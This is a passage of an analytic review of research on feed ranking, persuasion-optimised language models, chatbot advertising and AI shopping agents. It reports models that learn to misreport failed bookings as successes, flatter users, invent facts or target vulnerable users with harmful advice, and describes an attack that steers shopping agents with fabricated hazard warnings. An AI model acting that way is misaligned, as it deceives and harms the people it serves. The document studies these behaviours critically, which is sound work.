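Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more (about 19 seconds) on X. Since outsiders with a browser extension could increase the use of X, the platform's own ranking evidently wasn't maximising the time these people spent there, at least on their computers. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who got the added news or the posts that challenged stereotypes.

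The extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, so participants may have seen plenty of unaltered feeds. Nearly 17,000 people answered the first survey, but only 3,739 answered the last. The researchers found no sign that particular groups had dropped out of one ranking more than another, but those who stayed to the end may have been unusually patient.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones and encourage people to write more constructive posts. That is reasonable, but Goodhart's law suggests that the software's compassion ratings would become less reliable. Nobody had any reason to write for a high rating when the ratings affected only a few thousand readers. If a high rating brought an audience of millions, people would learn to write posts that the software rates as compassionate, and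 some of those posts would be insincere.

### Position and attention

A ranking decides which posts appear and in what order. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of order alone. The researchers showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. They rotated each set of ten across participants so that every post appeared in every position.

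Participants picked the top post in about 36% of viewings, and a post in the lower half in about 23%. In a statistical model that accounted for the posts and the participants' interests, being in the lower half reduced the odds of selection by about 40%. The odds were also 40% higher for a post on a topic the participant had said they liked.

The order of posts changed what participants chose to read, but when asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content and only 4.6% mentioned the position. They also rated a post as no more relevant, trustworthy or well made when it was at the top. The numbers of comments and upvotes had no detectable effect, which is a little reassuring about swarms that upvote their own posts, although posts on this feed are all popular already.

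The task was artificial because participants had to choose something and had only ten posts to look at. Real feeds run to hundreds of posts, and many readers never get near the bottom, so position probably has a larger effect over a whole feed than it did in this experiment.

Position also makes clicks harder to interpret. In the experiment, a post got about one and a half times as many selections at the top as in the lower half, purely because of its position. A ranking system that ignored this would treat the extra clicks as a sign of quality and keep the post at the top, where it would get more of them. Engineers can correct for position, for example by occasionally shuffling posts, but then some readers get a worse feed. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment on online music markets in which rankings and download counts made success more unequal, and a song's quality only partly explained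 how often people listened to it.

Ranked feeds seem to concentrate attention. In the X experiment, the typical post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Part of that gap arises because a chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had little time to collect likes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation of a chronological feed in which engagement fell on average but spread more evenly among the accounts that people already followed.

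### Whether people want what the ranking picks

Defenders of engagement ranking usually argue that people's behaviour shows it gives them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by asking 806 Twitter users. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the participant about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

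| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |

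Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better, which counts against critics who describe engagement ranking as imposed on unwilling users. But the advantage was tiny for a system built to personalise a feed, and with political tweets people preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but at least for politics, time spent was a poor measure of what people said they wanted.

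Participants reported these opinions about the other side straight after each tweet, so the opinions may have faded within minutes. That could explain why Milli and colleagues found worse feelings towards opponents, while Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between parties after seven weeks on the same platform's ranking. Milli and colleagues' participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

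Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that, in the study of 715 X users described earlier, the ranking conflicted more with the values of left-leaning users. In the seven-week experiment, Democrats' opinions hardly changed. People who often see posts they dislike may therefore become irritated and write many angry replies without coming to agree with the posts.

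*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compares the news young adults say they want with the news they engage with. Researchers showed them a mock feed of eight posts and recorded which ones they engaged with. The participants then divided a budget of coins among types of content, according to how much of each they wanted. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This definition misses people who scrolled past serious journalism but then gave it coins.

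Ranking posts by what people say they want also has the drawback that it can reduce their exposure to opposing views. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before.

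Many tweets tied in the ranking because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might do better. But it would first have to collect survey answers, and people click far more often than they fill in surveys.

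### Posts written for the ranking

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so hardly anyone who writes posts had a reason to behave differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the experiments therefore miss a second effect. People who post learn which messages the rankings reward, and this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone, including readers who prefer a chronological feed.

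If ranking also changes what people post, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one understates its influence, because both feeds draw on posts by people who have spent years learning what gets a response. A politician who has found that insults reach more people than policy will post insults, which then appear in both feeds. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could be small, since plenty of people post for their friends and pay little attention to how many responses they get. Those who post for a living have the strongest reason to adapt, and a language model lets them produce and test far more versions of each post.

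## Language models trained to win an audience

People who write for an audience can test drafts and keep the winner. They can also train a language model on what the audience picked, so that every later draft starts from what worked before. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else changes when a model learns this way. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value.

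El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model trained on 1,024 items and then wrote text for 1,024 new ones.

### One pitch through the loop

One of the products in the study is a protective case for a Garmin watch. The model receives the shop's description of the case and an instruction to stay true to it while encouraging customers to buy. It writes two pitches, reasoning before each. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then plays 20 customers. The sample characters in the paper come from films and include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer reads both pitches, comments on them and has to buy one of the products.

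El and Zou then train the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning behind it. With text feedback, it also learns to predict all 20 customers' comments. A comment can contain more information than a vote, such as a complaint that the pitch never mentions the material.

Before training, the model's pitch for the watch case didn't mention the material. The pitch included "high-quality materials" after rejection fine-tuning and "soft and flexible silicone material" after training with text feedback. The shop's description doesn't mention silicone, but the simulated customers see only the pitches, so they can't notice the discrepancy.

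### Gains and side effects

El and Zou had the trained and untrained versions compete for the same simulated audience and used GPT-4o to check their messages for bad behaviour. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% is a tie.

| Behaviour | Model | Win rate after training | Share of messages before | Share after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
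| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |
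| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

"Disinformation" here means any number that the source doesn't contain. For example, one post about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths where the article had "at least 78". This definition misses false claims without numbers, and it includes true figures from the model's training data if they aren't in the source. "Populism" means phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". About a quarter of the campaign statements contained such phrases even before training.

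The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is for Qwen alone. Its posts containing disinformation rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024, or from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is too large a change to be chance. But Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. Across the two models together, the share rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. El and Zou average the percentage changes instead, which gives a rise from a low base much more weight than a fall from a high one.

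The paper's claim that misalignment rose in nine of ten cases matches the ten rows above. Counting the two training methods separately gives 18 rises out of 20, and both exceptions are disinformation in Llama's posts. However, some of the rises are tiny. Llama's misleading pitches increased by 14.0%, or about three in 1,024, while three runs of the same check on the untrained model gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%. The abstract pairs this increase with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's side effects.

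The numbers mostly don't support the idea, implied by the word "bargain", that the models won by misleading people. Even if each of Llama's three extra misleading pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added only 0.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless the check missed a lot, most of the gain came from something else, such as a livelier tone. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. Invented numbers could explain a larger share of the success of Qwen's posts, but still less than half.

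El and Zou found a similar pattern with a second simulated audience, defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Win rates rose more on average than with the first audience, but only 13 of the 20 measures of bad behaviour increased. Misleading pitches and populism increased in every case, while the other results were mixed. The side effects therefore depend on the audience, and a model can sometimes win people over without them.

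### From simulated buyers to real markets

El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches by the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. If the choices were independent, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 59%. But the choices came from 38 people and covered only 49 products, and people who compare the same two pitches tend to agree. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for correlated judgements would make the 925 choices equivalent to about 330 independent ones, and the interval would be 51% to 62%. At a correlation of 0.2, the interval would include 50%.

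This test supports the claim that the gains carry over to people, though it measured stated preferences rather than purchases. It provides little evidence that misleading pitches sell better, because at the rate in the table only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading.

The experiment also has no rival firms. Both pitches in each training comparison come from the same model, whereas a real race to the bottom would need sellers who repeatedly retrain in response to each other. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone and warn others in a review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

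*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the responses of real audiences to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for adverts. Meta compared old adverts that differed only in their text to build a model that predicts which wording gets more clicks, then used its predictions to train AdLlama to write text likely to be clicked. For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers had access to either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a set of curated adverts.

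AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Training on an audience can therefore work in a real market, but Jiang and colleagues measured clicks and not accuracy, so the side effects are unknown. Advertisers choose which suggestions to run, which should catch some invented claims, since they presumably know their own products.

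In their 2025 study of British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing the side effects. They trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, much as El and Zou trained theirs on winning pitches. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and persuasion did not detectably improve. Perhaps the conversations came mostly from stronger models, and the smaller models picked up their accuracy. Either way, training on conversations that persuaded real people doesn't always make a model less truthful.

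### Keeping the gains without the inventions

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which fabrications are easier to count. A small model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and works from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model plays a juror and estimates the probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward is essentially the rise in that probability.

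Training the smaller of two prosecutor models against a juror who started at 10% increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. This side effect is far larger than those El and Zou found in *Moloch's Bargain*, perhaps because Wei and colleagues applied much more optimisation pressure. They rewarded the model's attempts over 100 rounds of training, while El and Zou made one pass over the better of two drafts.

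Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, but the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest. As far as the researchers could tell, not all the inventions were deliberate. When they asked the models whether the invented claims were true, the models often said they were, and they became worse at spotting the inventions as training went on.

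Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Instructions about which tactics to avoid, and practice on clean examples, helped at first but wore off as the training for persuasion continued.
- Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it, yet they used nearly as many bad tactics as before.
- Subtracting points for each bad tactic cut their number by more than half, but persuasion then improved by only about 27%.
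- Combining this penalty with clean examples from a stronger model worked best. Bad tactics fell by 72% for the smaller model and about 60% for the larger, while persuasion improved by 31% and 49%.

Training for persuasion alone had improved it by roughly 76% and 132%, so penalising bad tactics still reduced the gain. The penalty also reduced coercion, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the bad tactics at the end, so some of the improvement may come from bad tactics that this model does not detect.

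Two other papers suggest that success and deception don't always go together. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that bid against each other deceived without being told to. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more, but they didn't win more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning towards business goals raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points.

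### Training on users' approval

Companies that run chatbots can also train them on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

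In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded this, even when they were only 2% of users. It identified them by cues in their background and gave everyone else sensible advice, so a check on typical users would have found little wrong.

Meta's stated goal for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger is engagement, but users' reactions play a limited role in their training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found these reactions noisy, and Meta relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. The company predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released from July 2024 to April 2025 still raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

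In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward and other changes, including to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

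OpenAI called this an early assessment. Its account doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the ratings, which it would need to do to find out how much they contributed. The explanation is still plausible, since people often like being agreed with.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured flattery. It also did well in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, as reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said users preferred this version and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

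The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a proxy, though probably a better one. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem across the industry and had no easy fix.

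The operator of a swarm has to find an audience, but OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users, so one change in training altered the replies they received within two days. These users came to ChatGPT by choice and often for personal advice. Nobody measured how the change affected their beliefs or decisions.

Small tests often miss rare harms, which can still affect many people at this scale. Suppose the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000. A test on 50,000 people would have a 61% chance of including nobody who was harmed, while a release to 100 million people would harm about 1,000. Even if the test did include someone who was harmed, average ratings would hardly change, and that person might well have given a thumbs-up.

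OpenAI could withdraw the update because it controlled the only copy. No one could do the same if thousands of sellers had each trained a model on their own customers' clicks. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data as unsafe, but it accepted their sales pitches and social media posts. People who train a downloaded model face no such check, and each of El and Zou's training runs took only an hour or two on a single processor.

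## AI that steers shoppers and sellers that steer AI shoppers

A seller can use a language model to talk to customers as well as to write adverts. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much such a conversation changes what people pick. In January and February 2026, the study had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, believing they would receive it. The software secretly picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest.

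Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label.
- Chat placement: a chatbot that offered five books per search, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of all five.
- Active persuasion: the same chatbot, with instructions to talk people into the sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: a persuading chatbot, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
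- Hidden persuasion: a persuading chatbot with instructions to conceal that it was promoting anything.

In the table, the detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The last column shows how many fewer people wanted to keep their book after the researchers told them about the promotion.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval | Detection score | Change in keeping the book |
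|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placing sponsored books at the top of the search page had no detectable effect, given that people picking at random would have chosen one 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot also made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large one. If the instruction moved nobody from a sponsored book to an unsponsored one, it diverted about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. Salvi and colleagues tested five leading models and found no significant differences between them.

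The models praised the sponsored books with superlatives almost every time and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others, which they described flatly and with caveats. Chats with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary these tactics, so the link may not be causal. The models rarely made up facts. Shoppers can check a false claim about a book, but they are unlikely to notice that the chatbot could have praised another book more.

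### Labels and concealment

Only 22% of people in the active persuasion group reported any bias, though most of those who did could name a promoted book. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from about −12 to +1 points, so the labels may have done nothing or may have cut sponsored choices by as much as a fifth. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others, because the researchers recruited the labelled group about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

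The detection score was strangely low, at 35%, when the promoted books had a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some participants may also have thought that a promotion the shop had announced didn't need reporting.

The share of people persuaded was 14.8 points lower with the hidden version than with the labelled one, and this comparison was properly randomised. Models that had to hide their purpose toned down the sales pitch. In this experiment, a seller would have sold more sponsored books by labelling the chatbot than by hiding its purpose. Hiding it might become the better choice if shoppers learned to distrust labelled chatbots, since the hidden version still did far better than placement alone.

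### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created real conviction, because people valued books they had been talked into as much as other participants valued theirs.

But in every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book, though the books cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. The experiment therefore measured how easily a chatbot can steer a choice that people barely care about. Someone who would be about equally happy with any of five suitable novels has little reason to resist the sponsored one, because they lose little by taking it.

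The 5-point fall after the debriefing is a small share of all participants, but about one in seven of those who had kept their book. The fall in the search group was too small to distinguish from chance. Learning that a chatbot had been promoting something seems to have bothered people more than learning that a search page had.

Higher stakes could change the result in either direction. Someone buying a washing machine would probably read reviews or ask a friend, while Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online. But most people know less about pensions than about novels, and may depend more on an adviser. Real advertisers also try to match products to customers, whereas sponsorship in the study was random.

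A single session can't show what happens to trust over time. A reader who gets three dull recommendations may stop listening, while one who gets three good ones may become easier to steer. (In the end nobody received an e-book, and the researchers paid participants its price instead. They only learned of the problem after collecting the data, so it can't have affected anyone's choice.)

### Advertising inside chatbots

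OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes adverts at the bottom of answers for people on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

The business grew quickly. By late October, adverts were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts the business's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants from the whole conversation, and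 an auction helps decide which advert appears.

OpenAI says it labels adverts, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. If so, the adverts are much more like the e-book shop's placement versions than its persuading ones. The closest real product to a persuading chatbot is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing in September (*OpenAI's Reimagining advertising with AI*). A user who clicks an advert can chat with an agent that represents the advertiser. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents carry a clear label and stay separate from the user's original chat.

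Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* adds that businesses can also publish an unpaid version of the same agent. OpenAI builds the agent from the company's instructions and product list, and the customer pays on the company's site. Someone who opens a shoe company's agent knows that it represents the company, just as they would with a shop assistant. The chatbot in the e-book experiment, however, appeared to be comparing books on the reader's behalf, so the experiment's results may overstate what a Sponsored Agent could do.

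Outside data suggest that ChatGPT's adverts have had limited reach and success. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites an estimate that 43% of eligible American users see them. It also cites a working paper by Kaiser and Schulze, in which 0.37% of paid visits from ChatGPT to online shops led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% of paid visits from Google Search.

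Adobe's figures for Cyber Monday 2026 seem to contradict this, though both results could be right. Visits to American shops from AI services were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Adobe benefits from such findings because it sells a tool that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. But Kaiser and Schulze compared paid visits with other paid visits, while Adobe compared all clicks from AI services with all other traffic, including social media and email. People who click a link after a long conversation about a product may also have been close to buying it anyway.

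If both are right, a seller may gain more from a mention in the answer than from an advert below it, and sellers have begun to pursue such mentions. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes articles that *TIME* magazine makes for AI systems to read, which can include information that brands pay for. A chatbot that summarises such an article may leave out its "sponsored" label. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked the material.

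### How much agents buy

Some AI agents now complete the purchase too. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can find a product, fill in the forms and pay. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes how Reuters gave Muse $200 to buy gifts for five invented relatives. Muse asked for approval before each purchase and bought several gifts, but other attempts failed because shops blocked it. It set a $60 limit for athletic shoes and suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas also sell plenty of shoes below that price.

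Most figures on adoption come from companies that sell services to shops. Salesforce estimates that 8% of American shoppers have let an agent buy something and one in five begin their search in an AI tool, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. The Reuters report also includes an estimate by the software company Global Payments that 39% of shoppers in China have bought through an agent.

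Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that AI agents placed 197 times as many orders around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Forter, which sells fraud protection, does not give the number of orders, so the increase could be from almost nothing. If agents had placed one order in 100,000 in 2025, a 197-fold increase would bring them to only about one in 500. The concentration of orders among a few agents is more informative. Three placed 90% of the agents' orders in the last full week of November: Muse (53%), Grok (19%) and ChatGPT (18%).

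In the year to July 2025, before agents like Muse existed, ChatGPT accounted for under 0.2% of visits to 973 online shops (PPC Land's *ChatGPT traffic underperforms Google in e-commerce study*). Agents' purchases have surely grown since, but none of these figures shows that they are a large share of retail sales.

### How shopping agents choose

The most detailed test of how agents pick products is by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock shop displaying eight products in two rows of four, and asked three models to choose one for a typical person. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges thousands of times to measure the effect of each.

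To analyse the choices, they used a standard model called a conditional logit. Each feature of a product adds to or subtracts from its score U, and the chance that the agent picks the product is

probability = e^U ÷ (sum of e^U over all eight products)

For one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.897 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 6.7. If the agent would otherwise pick a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the badge raises the odds to 6.7 to 9, or a 43% chance. The table shows how other changes would affect the same product. The figures for price and position follow from the published coefficients.

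| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents mostly responded as a sensible shopper would, and their sensitivity to price was similar to people's. But a badge swayed them far more than a 10% discount did, and so did a place in the top row for two of the three models. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much. They also made plain mistakes. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the higher-rated one about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%.

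Adding a "Sponsored" tag to a product without changing its position made the agents less likely to buy it. This is encouraging, given how little labels seemed to help the e-book readers, but it also gives sellers a reason to prefer untagged forms of influence.

Sellers can influence AI shoppers by rewriting product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues used a separate AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of cases, but some changes were very large, including a 23.6-point gain for a phone cover. A clearer description can also help buyers, so not all of this is manipulation. If every seller did the same, many of the gains would presumably cancel out.

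Testing each description took only 200 simulated purchases. The operator of a swarm needs a large human audience to compare two messages, but a seller who wants to influence a shopping agent can test descriptions on the same model the agent uses, as often as they can afford, before any customer sees the result. This removes one of the main limits on optimisation pressure.

These models date from mid-2025, and the agents had no information about the customer. The agent's habits would matter less if a person asked for a quiet washing machine under $500. Still, the order of products seems to have remained important. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* reports a small test in which nine models bought an obviously fake bargain 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it wasn't.

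Shops often control that order. Since 24 November 2026 Muse has been able to buy from Walmart through a connection that Walmart runs. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* explains that customers can set a spending limit or approve every purchase. Walmart selects the products that Muse can consider, whereas people who use Walmart's website can scroll past the first results. Walmart has not said how it ranks the products it offers Muse or whether sellers can pay for a place.

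### Warnings about invented hazards

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, examined a way to use an agent's caution against its user. A seller invents a substance and truthfully states in a listing that the product does not contain it, without mentioning competitors. If the agent looks the substance up and finds fabricated health warnings, it may prefer that product to rivals that don't mention the substance.

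The researchers tested 12 models on beauty products, food supplements, job adverts and rental homes. Each model ranked seven items, one of which mentioned an invented hazard. The researchers checked whether that item reached the top two more often than it did without the trick. When the warning appeared as a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories. With the GPT-5.4 and Grok models, the trick usually made no difference or backfired.

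More capable models were more likely than weaker ones from the same company to look up the unfamiliar term. Looking up unfamiliar terms, avoiding possible harm and giving a clear recommendation are normally good habits. The trick works by combining them, so a safety test that checks each habit separately can miss it.

When the researchers asked directly whether the invented hazards were real, most models correctly identified them as fake, but they hardly ever did so while ranking products. In one case Claude Opus 4.8 called the warning fabricated but promoted the product anyway.

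Agents can't solve the problem by ignoring every unfamiliar term, because some new hazards are real. The researchers tested how well models could tell real concepts from invented ones by name alone. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random real concept as more believable than a random invented one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Scores were at least 0.98 for well-established concepts, but between 0.56 and 0.71 for concepts that had appeared since February 2026.

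Davidson and colleagues supplied the search results themselves, so the experiment did not test whether fabricated warnings would reach an agent on the real web. It also doesn't show that any seller has used the method. The researchers also checked the rules of 15 online platforms. All require sellers to tell the truth about their own products, but none prohibits content designed to manipulate an AI agent. The researchers recommend that platforms prohibit such content and enforce the rule with spot checks, since checking every listing would cost too much.

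### From one model's habits to a whole market

Human shoppers have odd habits too, but these vary from person to person, so their effects partly cancel out. The effects add up when a million copies of one agent shop with the same habits.

When a model changes how often it picks a product, the product's market share changes by roughly that difference times the share of all purchases that agents make, times the share of those that go through the model. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 chose a particular Fitbit about 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 45% of the time. Suppose agents make 10% of all purchases, one model handles 53% of those, and an update raises its rate of choosing the Fitbit from 25% to 45%. The Fitbit gains 0.10 × 0.53 × 20, or about 1.1 percentage points of the market, without any change in the product or its price. If agents made half of all purchases, it would gain 5.3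 points.

Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and purchases moved between products. A seller could lose a good part of its agent customers overnight without knowing why.

Whether agents will make demand more uniform depends on how much the models differ. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that leading models learn from overlapping text and are trained in similar ways, and cites early evidence that their choices vary less than people's. In the mock shop, some brands of stapler never sold. But the three models tended to pick from different columns and often chose different products, so a market with several popular agents would be less lopsided than a market with one. All three were more likely to pick products in the top row or with the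 "Overall Pick" badge, so whoever runs the shop can influence every agent.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a shop and its sellers can learn to exploit the same bias in AI shoppers without planning or agreeing to do so. The shop sells its best positions to the highest bidders, and the sellers keep whatever wording sells. If AI shoppers tend to pick the first product, sellers pay more to be first and the shop earns more, although neither may know why the position works so well. The paper also cites a study in which responding first gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did.

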